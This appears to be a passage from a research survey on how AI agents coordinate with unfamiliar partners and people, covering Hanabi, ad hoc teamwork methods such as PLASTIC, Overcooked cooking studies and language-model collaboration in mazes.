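The rows in italics are reference points, since entrants don't get the full data. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, played only 100 games. Other-Play's median of 19 is much higher than its mean, so it must have had many good games and a fair number with very low scores. A game that ends on the third lost life counts as zero here.

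### When a model of people pays

The method in the second row clones human play, then trains an agent to do as well as possible with the clone. Trained on the released games, the clone predicted 46% of unseen human moves, and the agent scored 1.63 points lower than off-belief learning, which used no human data. Trained on the full dataset, the clone predicted 67% of moves, and the agent scored 1.55 points higher than off-belief learning.

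As with the guesses about novices and experts in the first section, the model helps only once it is accurate enough. This method reaches that point somewhere between 1,858 and 101,000 games, and a method that learned more from each game would need fewer.

The score of 22.59 probably overstates the human model's benefit somewhat. The proxies were initially trained to imitate the same games, so this agent had practised with a partner much like those in the test. Its advantage over off-belief learning might be smaller with real players from the site and could disappear with players from elsewhere.

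The agent has learned how hanab.live players as a group tend to use hints, but it starts every game the same way, with no record of the person it is playing with. In this report's terms, it is still a generic partner, but one fitted to a narrower population.

### Human-regularised search with real players

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) did test such agents with people in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*. They started from about 240,000 games on another site, BoardGameArena, with an average score of only 15.88. A model that simply imitates players of mixed skill tends to play like an average one, so they wanted a human model that also covered stronger players.

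Their method, piKL3, has three steps. The first improves the clone by *search*, which tries out possible moves by simulating how the game would continue. To keep the improved play human, it weighs each move by

*probability that a person would make it × exp(expected score / λ)*

In an invented example, people choose move A 80% of the time and move B 20%, but B is worth half a point more. With λ = 1, the weights are 0.8 for A and about 0.33 for B, so the model chooses A, as most people do. With λ = 0.2, B's weight rises to about 2.4 and the model chooses B. Hu and colleagues varied λ to generate games at a range of skill levels, then trained a new human model on those games.

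The second step trains the agent as a best response to this model, with a mild preference for moves that people would make, so that it doesn't exploit quirks of the model that no person shares. The third step adds search during real games, mainly to catch serious mistakes in positions that the agent didn't see in training.

In the first experiment, 56 players of mixed ability each played one game with a human expert, one with piKL3, and one with a simpler agent trained as a best response to a behavioral clone. No one knew their partner's identity.

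| Players | With human experts | With the simpler agent | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

The other two were newcomers. Both agents averaged more than the human experts, although the groups are small and the difference between the two agents is well within the noise. The experts scored 23.14 with each other and 9.12 with beginners. Hu and colleagues attribute the higher score to a few well-known sets of conventions that experts recognise quickly. Those conventions help a great deal among experts, but they don't seem to help much, and may even hurt, with someone who has never heard of them.

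In the second experiment, experts played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents and knowing which one they were playing with. They averaged 22.23 with piKL3 and 21.21 with the simpler agent, but the difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.097). Both averages are higher than the experts' scores in the single games. The experts may have learned how the agents play, though the two experiments may also have involved different experts.

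The agents did not learn about the experts in return. During training, the human model took a player's λ as an input, in effect a rough label for skill. For the real games, Hu and colleagues used a version without this input so that piKL3 wouldn't have to estimate λ for each partner. They leave adapting to individual players over repeated games to future work.

### What cross-play between seeds measures

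Much of this research relies on cross-play between agents that share the same code and differ only in their random seed, but real strangers would write their own code. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters, using Other-Play and another cooperative card game, Yokai. The researchers trained eight agents on each of 22 versions of the program, which differed in details such as the type of network and the learning schedule. They dropped the half of the versions that never learned to play competently. Among the other 11, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from different ones.

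So seeds seem to be a fair substitute for separate implementations in this test. But the test covered only one game and one coordination method, and a single team made all the variations, which probably differ less than programs written by people working independently.

Cross-play also doesn't measure how well an agent plays with partners produced by a different method. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), self-play agents that received a bonus for varying their moves during training scored 24.43 in Hanabi with agents from other seeds, but only 11.64 with the human proxies. The agents had all learned the same way to play, which differed from the proxies' way. A high cross-play score therefore doesn't show that an agent can work with people, though a low one is still a warning sign.

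### Language models write the player

Language models have improved a lot since DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.91. Chirra and colleagues gave each model two hours to write a program that plays Hanabi, rather than asking the model to choose each move. They told it to make the program work with partners that somebody else had written, but the model could test the program only by pairing it with copies of itself. In some runs, the model also received the basic level of the H-group conventions as text.

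The programs then played with the human proxies and with Will-Hanabi, a bot that enthusiasts wrote to follow the same conventions.

| Agent | With itself | Across separate runs | With human proxies | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with varied moves | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's program | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
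| The same, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra's program, given the conventions | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Hybrid, guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

(Off-belief learning scores lower with the proxies here than the 21.04 in the challenge. Chirra and colleagues averaged four trained agents and report a higher self-play score for the proxies, so the two tables aren't strictly comparable.)

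Even without the text, Fable's program played about as well as off-belief learning with the proxies and far better with Will-Hanabi. With the text, its score with Will-Hanabi came close to the 21.05 that Will-Hanabi scores with itself, but the text didn't clearly help with the proxies. People on the site mix and adapt the conventions, and a beginner's guide can't cover everything they do.

The hybrid did best with both kinds of partner. It is a neural network that learns through self-play, with a penalty when its moves differ from those of GPT-6 Astra's program. It gets its conventions from the program and learns through extensive self-play to track hidden cards carefully, a skill that is hard to write out as code.

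This changes the lesson of the 2025 table, because knowledge of a community can come from its written conventions, if it has them, instead of from 100,000 recorded games. However, the models already knew most of the H-group rules from their training, earning 83% to 89% of the points when asked to recall them. They applied the rules correctly in only 42% to 75% of example positions. No people took part, so how the hybrid would do with them is unknown.

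Off-belief learning scored 5.19 with Will-Hanabi and 19.70 with the proxies, which suggests that the proxies cope better with unconventional moves. The proxies use the whole history of the game, so they can respond when a partner's moves don't fit the conventions. A bot that follows written rules may keep misreading those moves. Players often notice such a mismatch and adjust during the game, which Hu and colleagues (2021) list as something off-belief learning can't do. An agent with several convention guides would face a related problem, because it would have to work out from the first few moves which guide its partner was using.

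## Ad hoc teams that guess a teammate's type

*Ad hoc teamwork* includes working out a stranger's conventions while playing with them. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) posed the problem as a challenge to AI researchers. In its example, strangers in a foreign park see a man fall off his bicycle and injure himself badly. Somebody should call an ambulance, and somebody should check that he is breathing, but nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training, and they don't all speak the same language. A person with first-aid training should go to the cyclist, unless one of the others turns out to be a doctor.

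Methods for zero-shot coordination, such as Other-Play, aim to produce agents that coordinate well from the first move. In ad hoc teamwork, the designer controls only one agent, which must work with whatever teammates it gets. Mirsky and colleagues add that the teammates share a goal with the agent but may have other goals too, and may already know each other. Poor coordination at the start does little harm if the task is long enough for the agent to learn.

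Stone and colleagues also proposed a test for comparing two agents. The tester removes a random member from a team that can do the task and puts the first agent in the empty place. After repeating this with many teams and tasks, the tester does the same with the second agent. Only the team's score counts, so a skilled agent that gets in its teammates' way does badly.

### A library of types

*Collaborative Decision-Making in Ad Hoc Teams* (Nigam, 2026) still describes the problem as an open challenge. Its example is a rescue mission with robots from different organisations, where some robots take more risks than others. A newcomer can save time by assuming that teammates come in a limited number of *types*, such as cautious and bold searchers. It then only has to work out which type each robot fits, rather than study each one from scratch.

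Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, in *Making Friends on the Fly*, built an agent called PLASTIC that guesses its teammates' type. Before it meets a new team, the agent watches past teams and learns a model of each that predicts its members' next moves. Programmers can add other models by hand. With a new team, the agent usually starts by giving every model the same probability. After each move, it raises the probability of the models that predicted the move well and lowers the rest.

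To choose a move, the agent simulates many ways the task could continue. For each simulation, it draws one teammate type from its current belief, so a type with probability 0.7 controls the simulated teammates in about 70% of the simulations. It then makes the move with the best average result.

In an invented example, two robots from different makers share a warehouse, and one of them has two types in its library. At a crossing, type A gives way with probability 0.8 and type B with probability 0.3. Going first saves 10 seconds if the other robot gives way and costs 25 seconds if it doesn't. Waiting counts as zero. The two types start out equally likely. If the other robot gives way three times in a row, the probability of type A becomes

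*0.5 × 0.8³ / (0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.3³) = 0.512 / 0.539 ≈ 0.95*

| Times the other robot has given way | Probability of type A | Chance that it gives way next time | Average seconds saved by going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | −5.8 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.66 | −1.8 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 2.1 |

So the robot should start by waiting, and go first once it has seen the other give way twice. This is the same update that BAD makes, applied to the partner's policy instead of the hidden cards.

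The exact update has a weakness. If a model gives a move zero probability and the teammate makes that move, the model is out for good, even if it predicted everything else correctly. PLASTIC therefore multiplies each type's probability by

*1 − η(1 − p)*

and rescales. Here p is the probability that the type gave to the observed move, and η is a setting of at most 0.5. A complete miss then halves a type's weight at worst. The price is speed: with η = 0.5, the three moves in the example raise type A only to 0.73, and it takes about nine to reach 0.95. Barrett and colleagues say that informal tests favoured the softer rule.

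### Pursuit and soccer

In the *pursuit* task, four predators on a grid try to surround a prey that moves at random. PLASTIC controls one predator, and the score is the number of captures in 500 steps.

Some of the teammates came from 29 teams that computer science students had written for a course, without ad hoc teamwork in mind. PLASTIC's library held only four simple hand-written types, and none correctly modeled the students' predators. On a 20 × 20 grid, teams caught the prey an average of 13.36 times with PLASTIC as the fourth predator and 9.97 times with the student's own.

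An agent with four wrong models therefore did better than the player each team was designed around. But this comparison doesn't separate knowledge of the teammates from skill at planning. Barrett and colleagues scored how well the four models predicted the students' predators at 0.098, on a scale where 0 is blind guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Much of the gain probably came from planning, and the agent may have needed to know only that the others would head for the prey.

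Models learned from the other 28 student teams predicted much better, at 0.280. Adding a model of the current team raised this only to 0.301, so most of what could be learned about a team could be learned from other teams. Still, PLASTIC caught the prey significantly more often when it added one more model, built from the old data and 100 steps of watching the new team, than when it used the old models alone.

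Simulated soccer is too complicated for this kind of planning. The agent instead learned a separate policy for each of seven teams, most of them from the 2013 RoboCup competition, by practising 100,000 short attacks with each. In tests, it compared its teammates' movements with its records of each team and used the policy for the most likely team.

Soccer also offers a fairer comparison with a generic partner, because Barrett and colleagues trained a single policy on the data from all seven teams. With two attackers against two defenders, this policy scored in 38.2% of attacks. An agent that tried out the seven specialised policies and counted goals reached 41.8%, but only after about 10,000 attacks. PLASTIC matched the correct specialised policy within 25 attacks. After five, it already ranked the right team as most likely 90% of the time, because it could use every movement as evidence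 instead of waiting for goals.

Knowing the teammate therefore added three or four goals per hundred attacks. The single policy chose its actions from the current positions alone, and one with memory might have done better, like the cooking agent in the first section. Every soccer team in the test was also in the library, so PLASTIC only had to recognise a team it had practised with, which is easier than coping with a new one.

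### When no type fits

Suppose the other robot in the warehouse belongs to neither type and gives way 60% of the time. After 100 crossings, it has given way 60 times. The exact update then puts the probability of type A above 0.999, and the softer rule puts it at 0.996. The first robot now predicts that the other will give way 80% of the time, so it always goes first and loses 4 seconds per crossing on average. If the other robot had given way 50 times, the exact update would have made type B almost certain.

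The probabilities must add up to 1 across the library, so the robot can be nearly certain of a type only because it fits much better than the others. More evidence makes the robot more confident but doesn't improve its model. Comparing the teammate's behavior with the type's predictions would reveal the problem, because a type A teammate should give way about 80 times in 100, and 60 is much too low to be chance. The robot could then go back to waiting.

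A teammate can also change. PLASTIC assumes that teammates follow fixed rules, but Stone and colleagues describe a game in which a teammate learns. An expert and a novice take turns pulling one of three levers. The expert knows each lever's average reward, and only the expert can reach the best lever. The novice pulls whichever of the other two has given more reward so far.

Suppose the levers give about 10, 8 and 5 points. The novice has pulled the second and third once each, and the second gave only 4, so the novice now prefers the third. If the expert pulls the second lever and gets 8, that lever's average rises to 6 and the novice switches to it. The expert gives up about 2 points by not pulling the first lever, and the novice gains about 3 points on every later turn. The expert can see this opportunity only if it has a model of how the novice learns.

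### Teammates that need different responses

A computer can generate a much larger library of teammates than people can write, but a large library may still have little useful variety. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman, Fosong and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two players who have to meet at a landmark. Suppose ten training teammates walk to landmark A by ten different routes. An agent can handle all of them by going to A, but it will then fail with a teammate who prefers B.

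Rahman and colleagues therefore generate teammates that need different best responses. They train each teammate along with its own best response, then score every teammate with every best response. If C(i, j) is the score of teammate i with the best response to teammate j, the *best-response diversity* of the set is

*sum of C(i, i) over all i + sum of [C(i, i) − C(i, j)] + [C(i, i) − C(j, i)] over all i ≠ j*

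If two teammates both go to A, all four pairings score 1 and the diversity is 2. If one goes to A and the other to B, the mismatched pairings score 0 and the diversity rises to 6.

The researchers then trained PLASTIC agents with the generated teammates. In a game with four possible meeting points and in a foraging game, these agents generally did better with competent strangers than agents trained with teammates from earlier methods. In a cooking game, they did worse when the strangers could complete only part of the recipe. The method generates teammates who do very well with the right partner, so it gives an agent little of the practice with weak teammates that an assistant for beginners would need.

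### Training for the worst partner

Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, keep the training partners as they are and change how often the agent meets each one. Training usually gives every partner an equal share. Their method keeps measuring the agent's score with each partner and shifts practice towards those with whom it does worst. If β is a mixture of partners and U(π, β) is the average score of policy π with that mixture, the method looks for the policy with the highest

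*minimum over all β of U(π, β)*

This makes it a population-robust policy in the worst-case sense. In a second version, the agent trains more with the partners where its *regret* is highest. Regret is the gap between the agent's score with a partner and the best possible score with that partner, so the agent doesn't waste time on partners with whom nobody could do well.

They tested the agents in a game in which two cooks earn 20 points for each soup they deliver. These are the scores with unfamiliar partners:

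| Practice during training | Average | With the worst partner |
|---|---|---|
| Most with the lowest-scoring partners | 195.7 | 66.0 |
| Most with the highest-regret partners | 172.2 | 65.1 |
| Equal shares | 151.4 | 33.6 |
| Self-play | 117.4 | 6.7 |

The worst-case agent's higher averages are surprising, because equal shares should give the best average, at least with the training partners. Even with those partners, the worst-case agent scored 266.9 and the equal-shares agent 209.7. The equal-shares agent evidently hadn't learned all it could in its 40 million steps. Villin and colleagues suggest that a shifting mixture works like a curriculum and speeds up learning. If so, longer training might shrink the worst-case agent's advantage.

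Preparing for the worst can also make an agent too pessimistic. The researchers ran a three-round prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The worst-case agent practised so much with the worst partner, which always defects, that it learned to defect and never learned how to play with a cooperative partner. It scored at least 3 points with every partner, but with some it fell 9 points short of the best possible score. Training on regret, which measures this shortfall, cut the largest shortfall to 3.79 points, and the agent still scored at least 2.26 points with every partner.

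Villin and colleagues also prove that the worst-case score carries over to new partners who are similar enough to the training ones. The guarantee is weak, because the loss it allows grows with the square of the number of steps. For the new partners in the three-round game, it allows a loss of 11.25 points when the agent had only 3 to lose. (In practice the worst score stayed at 3.)

### Separating the task from the partner

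An agent that meets the same partner again shouldn't have to start over. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, split an agent's policy into a *task module*, which it uses with everyone, and a *partner module* for each partner. The agent combines them by multiplication:

*probability of an action with partner i ∝ task module's probability × partner module i's probability*

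In the running example, two players each choose one of four levers and score if they both pull the same good one. In situation A, only lever 1 is good. In situation B, levers 2 and 4 are equally good, so the pair needs a convention for choosing between them.

Training pushes the task module towards the average of the best responses to all the training partners. If half of those partners pull lever 2 in situation B and half pull lever 4, the task module gives each lever a probability of 0.5. With a new partner, the agent keeps the task module and starts a blank partner module. It pulls lever 1 in situation A straight away, and in situation B it has an even chance of matching the partner, compared with one in four if it knew nothing. If the partner pulls lever 4, the agent can learn this as a fact about that partner without changing what it knows about the game.

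When a familiar partner starts a new task, the agent keeps the partner module and learns new rules. This works only if people keep their conventions when the task changes, so Shih and colleagues also tested that assumption in a study with pairs of people.

The partner module is a small model of the partner that mainly covers the choices that skill at the task doesn't determine. But Shih and colleagues assume that a partner's choice in one situation gives no information about their choices in others. PLASTIC relies on the opposite assumption. It identifies a partner's type from a few moves and uses that type to predict the rest, including moves it has never seen this partner make. The risk is that it picks the wrong type. An agent that learns each convention separately avoids that mistake but needs to see more of the partner's moves.

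### Language models that can ask

Agents that communicate in words can also tell a stranger which conventions they are using. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 language models on small mazes. Two agents each received a 6 × 6 map with about half the squares hidden, and together the two maps showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move, but they could describe the maze however they liked. For comparison, the researchers gave single agents either the full map or both half-maps.

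Alone with the full map, half of the models were nearly perfect. Having to combine two half-maps clearly hurt about a third of them. When they had to work with a second agent, almost all did worse than they had alone. Small models that developers had trained to imitate larger ones tended to lose the most. (All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Larger models and those that reason before answering already tended to do better, so the gap may be smaller now.)

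In these tests the second agent was a copy of the first, so the *collaboration gap* can't come from differences between models. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, the first gave coordinates as row and column, without saying so, and the second read them as column and row. The mistake wasn't obvious because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order. Unlike a Hanabi agent trained by self-play, a language model has learned many conventions, and two copies can easily use different ones.

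Stronger models often prevented this in their first message. OpenAI's o3 explained its coordinate system, gave its starting position, asked for the missing squares and proposed the next steps. GPT-4.1 mini, which could also solve the mazes alone, explained only what the symbols on its map meant.

Davidson and colleagues also paired different models and found that the result depended heavily on which one spoke first. When a stronger model such as o3 wrote the opening messages and a weaker one took over, the pair recovered much of the lost performance. Writing such an opening requires no knowledge of the partner, so a generic assistant could do it with anyone.

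## Cooking with people in Overcooked

Overcooked is a video game about cooks who share a kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a research version to test whether an agent needs a model of people to work with them (*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*). Unlike the language models in the last section, which could explain their coordinates before making a move, players in this version can't send messages and have to coordinate through their actions.

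Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving hatch. Each soup earns the team 20 points. At every step, a player moves, stands still or interacts with whatever is in front of them. Both players can see the whole kitchen, so each is mainly uncertain about what their partner will do next, how good their partner is and how their partner likes to divide the work.

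The five standard kitchens require different kinds of coordination. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily bump into each other. Coordination Ring is a loop that works well in either direction, as long as both cooks go the same way. Forced Coordination puts the ingredients on one side of a wall of counters and the pots on the other, so neither cook can make soup alone. In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is better placed to fill the pots and the other to serve. In Counter Circuit, the cooks can carry onions around a long counter or pass them across it. Passing is faster but only works if the partner picks the onions up.

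Carroll and colleagues start by arguing that assuming the other player is perfect is safe in competition but can lower the score in cooperation. In one of their small examples, an agent chooses a move that guarantees it 3 points against a perfect opponent, and it gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the other, the players share a score. The agent chooses the branch that leads to 8 points if its partner plays perfectly, but the partner makes a mistake and they both get 1.

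### A cloned human to practise with

Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing together online and kept 12 to 17 games per kitchen. They randomly split the games into two groups and used behaviour cloning to train a model on each. They trained the agent with one model and tested it with the other, which served as the human proxy, so the agent had never played with its test partner before.

The clones were crude and sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so the researchers made them take a random action after three steps in the same place. In three kitchens, most clones still did about as well as an average person, but they were much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

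In most kitchens, an agent that practised only with a competent clone tended to let the clone do the cooking. The researchers therefore started with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copy of itself with the clone. The resulting agent did much better with the human proxy than agents trained only by self-play. Those agents had excellent scores with themselves, but with the proxy they struggled to match even a plain clone. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agent that had practised with a clone used both pots, while the self-play agents had learned to use only one. If their partner filled the other, they waited uselessly for soup from their usual pot.

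How much harm a wrong model does depends partly on how the agent uses it. Carroll and colleagues also built a planner, which predicts its partner's moves and searches for its own best sequence of moves. It did well when it used the test proxy itself as its model of the partner. It did much worse with the training clone, although the two clones differed mainly in which games they had copied. To keep the search manageable, the researchers had removed all randomness from the players' choices. The planner and the proxy often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game, scoring little or nothing. The learning agent had practised with the same imperfect clone, but the clone's moves varied, which probably made the agent less fragile.

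Then 60 people each played in all five kitchens with one of three agents. The agent trained with a clone beat both of its rivals in three kitchens and roughly matched the better one in the other two. Its overall lead was significant but smaller than in simulation. (It also depended on which games counted. The researchers had removed 41 games, some of them incomplete and others in which participants seemed to be getting in the agent's way to see what it would do. With the uncooperative games put back, the lead over self-play narrowly missed significance, at p = 0.06.)

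Carroll and colleagues suspect that the gap shrank because people adapt and the proxy doesn't. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents kept taking one route to the hatch even when someone was standing in it, and people learned to get out of the way. A fixed proxy can therefore exaggerate how much an inflexible agent lowers the score, though it can't measure how annoying the agent is to work with.

The clone's benefit might have come from the variety it added to training rather than from its resemblance to people. A clone acts less predictably than a well-trained agent, so practising with one takes an agent through more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, partly because training with a small population of artificial partners had not solved the problem.

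### Many partners and no human data

That population had only three agents, which trained together and could easily pick up the same habits. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random seed, so some might learn to walk clockwise and others anticlockwise. They kept three versions of each agent: one from before training, one from partway through that scored half as well as the finished agent, and the finished agent. This gave them 96 partners that varied in skill and conventions.

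A new agent with memory then learned to get the highest average score with these partners. The partners had stopped learning, so the new agent had to adapt to them. Strouse and colleagues call this method *fictitious co-play*. In this report's terms, it produces a population-robust policy that can adapt within a session.

The weak partners turned out to be essential. These are the average numbers of soups per game in simulation:

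| Test partner | Agent trained with partners of all skill levels | Agent trained with finished partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

In most kitchens, a cook with a useless partner can still make soup alone, but the agent that had practised only with experts hardly ever did. Adding more training partners also helped, up to a point. With the human proxy, the average rose from 8.4 soups with 4 training agents to 10.6 with 32, but only to 10.8 with 128.

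Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with a range of agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a cloned human. People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent, although their preference for it over the clone-trained agent was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). It moved around more than the other agents, which suggests it got stuck less often, and it used the two pots almost equally, as people do.

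This is good evidence that variety alone can help a lot. But the test put the human model at a disadvantage, because the researchers recorded only five games per kitchen and split them between the training clone and the test proxy. (Their clones scored higher than the earlier ones in three kitchens and lower in two, so they weren't obviously worse.) In Hanabi, training with a cloned human overtook the best method without human data only when the clone had learned from far more games. Beating a clone trained on so few games therefore doesn't show how a better human model would do.

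### The player who wants tomato soup

All 96 of those partners learned from the same reward, so they had the same goal and differed only in how they pursued it. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, found a kitchen where this causes problems. Soup there can be made with three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are farther away, so onion soup earns points faster. Every partner that fictitious co-play produced in this kitchen cooked only onions.

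Suppose a person dislikes onions and starts a tomato soup. The agent has learned only to fetch onions, so it adds one to the pot. A mixed soup scores nothing, so both of them have wasted their work.

Yu and colleagues give some of the training partners goals of their own. Each such partner has a private reward of the form

*w₁ × (times event 1 happens) + w₂ × (times event 2 happens) + …*

The events include picking up a tomato and delivering a soup, and the weights are random. A partner with a high weight on tomatoes learns to use them even when this lowers the team's score. The researchers drop partners that behave too much alike, then combine the rest with an equal number of ordinary partners that pursue the game's score. The final agent practises with all 36 and learns to maximise the game score with each. Yu and colleagues call the method *hidden-utility self-play*.

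| In the kitchen with distant tomatoes | Fictitious co-play | Hidden-utility self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Score with a script that only adds tomatoes | 15.6 | 277.9 |
| Score with people who preferred onions | 343.7 | 340.3 |
| Wrong ingredients added to a pot with tomatoes, with people | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Tomatoes correctly added to such a pot, with people | 0 | 1.41 |

The script is an extreme case, since few people would keep adding tomatoes no matter what their partner did. The results with people are less dramatic and come from one of five groups into which the researchers divided 60 volunteers. Still, preparing for tomato lovers cost almost nothing with people who preferred onions. (Taking the first two rows at face value, it raises the average score if more than about one partner in 80 acts like the script. This is very rough, because one row comes from a program and the other from people.)

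The new agent doesn't need a stored profile of the player, because it can see which soup they have started, but it needs to have learned that people might want either one. Yu and colleagues prove that some private reward can account for any fixed way of playing, though not for a person who changes in response to the agent. The method uses no recordings of people. In practice, it covers only preferences that the designer's list of events can express, so it relies on the designer's knowledge of what people might care about.

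### Generating new partners

Researchers can combine human data with artificial partners. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) use artificial play to improve the human model. They assume that people's play is usually closer to optimal than to random, so they start the model from optimal play and then train it on human data to capture where people fall short. Their models needed far less human data and often made better training partners than models based on human data alone.

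In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a model that can generate any number of new partners. Its encoder compresses a recorded game into 16 numbers that capture something of a player's style. Its decoder predicts the player's next action from those numbers and the game so far. After training, the researchers can give the decoder a new set of numbers to get a new partner, perhaps one whose style falls between those of two recorded players. The agent practises with a different partner in each game.

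The model can learn from artificial players, people or both. To use both, Liang and colleagues train it on many simulated games and then adjust it using a small number of human ones. They also encode the human games, average the results and generate partners with styles close to that average, so the agent spends less time on strategies that no person would use.

They tested nine agents with 80 people in Counter Circuit and in a harder kitchen with two recipes. These are the average scores for seven of them:

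| Training partners | Counter Circuit | Two-recipe kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play population | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Generated from that population | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| Population with a bonus for variety | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Generated from that population | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Cloned human | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Generated from human games | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Generated from the bonus population and human games | 91.1 | 93.1 |

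Here the cloned human beat fictitious co-play in both kitchens, the opposite of what Strouse and colleagues found. Liang and colleagues trained only 8 self-play agents for their population instead of 32. That may explain some of the difference but probably not all of it, because in the earlier simulations a population of 8 averaged 9.1 soups, not much below the 10.6 with 32. A more varied artificial population beat the clone in Counter Circuit but lost to it in the two-recipe kitchen. Human data seems to have helped most where players could choose what to cook, as the tomato example would suggest.

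The mixed method had the highest average in both kitchens. But in the two-recipe kitchen its lead over the cloned human was not statistically significant (p = 0.43), and the simpler method did nearly as well.

Liang and colleagues also tried an agent with an explicit partner model. It estimated the other player's 16 numbers during the game and chose its actions accordingly. In simulation it learned faster, but its scores fell as training continued, apparently because it relied too closely on the encoder. The researchers left it out of the study with people.

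### Partner models that emerge in training

An agent might not need a separate component to model its partner. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents with a simple form of memory and rewarded them only for the team's cooking. The partners varied in how fast they could fill the pots and serve the soup. The agents couldn't see these speeds directly, but an extra action let them choose which of the two jobs their partner did.

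The agents tended to assign each unfamiliar partner to the job that partner was faster at. To find out what the agents had represented internally, the researchers used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal state. At the start of a game, the probes predicted the partner's speeds no better than chance, but they became more accurate as the agent saw more of its partner.

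This happened much less under other conditions:

- Agents that had trained with only one partner held less information about their partners' speeds.
- Agents that couldn't assign jobs held the least, even though they had trained with the full range of partners.
- Agents that were too fast themselves learned to play the same way with everyone.

The first section's formula helps explain the pattern. Knowing the partner has no value if one policy is best with everybody. An agent that can do all the work itself has little reason to learn whether its partner is good at serving, and an agent that can't assign jobs has fewer ways to use that information.

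A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the job assignments are important additional evidence. The researchers also trained agents with partners that sometimes changed mid-game, then tested the agents by replacing a partner who was good at one job with one who was good at the other. The agents moved the new partner to the job it was better at, and soup production recovered.

In another experiment, agents could see only their own square and what they were holding. Those trained with varied partners still delivered 9.4 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with one partner and 1.1 for agents without memory. The first group must have been inferring their partner's ability from results such as whether there was soup to serve. However, all of these partners were artificial and differed only in speed or in how often they acted at random. The agents could also set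 their partner's job with a button, which real teammates don't usually allow.

### Choosing among specialists

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) questions whether training one agent with many partners is enough. It argues that the agent tends to settle for a policy that works tolerably with everyone, because learning to adapt is harder.

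In their small example, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, and Bob tries to guess the number. They play 16 rounds, and Bob learns the true number after each. If each number has its own signal, there are 24 possible codes. A Bob with a good memory could learn any of them within a few rounds and guess correctly in the remaining ones. But as the number of Alices in training grew, a single Bob agent had trouble adapting to all their codes and did worse than a method that chose among specialised Bobs.

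For Overcooked, Ni and colleagues first group the training partners by how well they work together. If S(A, B) is the score when A's cook works with B's, the similarity of two pairs is

*[S(A, B) + S(B, A)] / [S(A, A) + S(B, B)]*

Suppose two pairs each score 100 on their own, and exchanging cooks gives scores of 80 and 60. Their similarity is 140/200, or 0.7. The researchers group pairs with high similarity and train a specialist agent for each group.

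During a game, several networks predict what the partner is about to do, such as fetching an onion or delivering a dish. One network was trained on all the partners, and each of the others was trained on one group. The system finds the group network whose predictions have been closest to the general network's and uses that group's specialist. At the start, when it has no data on the partner, it picks a specialist at random.

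With unfamiliar artificial partners, the system matched or beat a single generalist agent in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when the players could see only part of the kitchen. In Counter Circuit, its advantage grew as the researchers added training partners. It also had a higher average score than a system that, much like PLASTIC, chose specialists by Bayesian updating. But the Bayesian system more often took the same action as the partner's original teammate, so matching that teammate's actions doesn't reliably predict the score.

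Dividing a hard learning problem into easier ones evidently helped here. But the tests included no people, and they don't rule out that a single agent would learn to adapt with better training.

### New kitchens as well as new partners

Most of these agents had trained in the same kitchens where they were later tested. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an agent trained in many kitchens might have to learn more general ways of working together. Researchers later found that even self-play agents worked better with people after such training. Zhang and colleagues combined many kitchens with many partners in a method they call *cross-environment co-play*.

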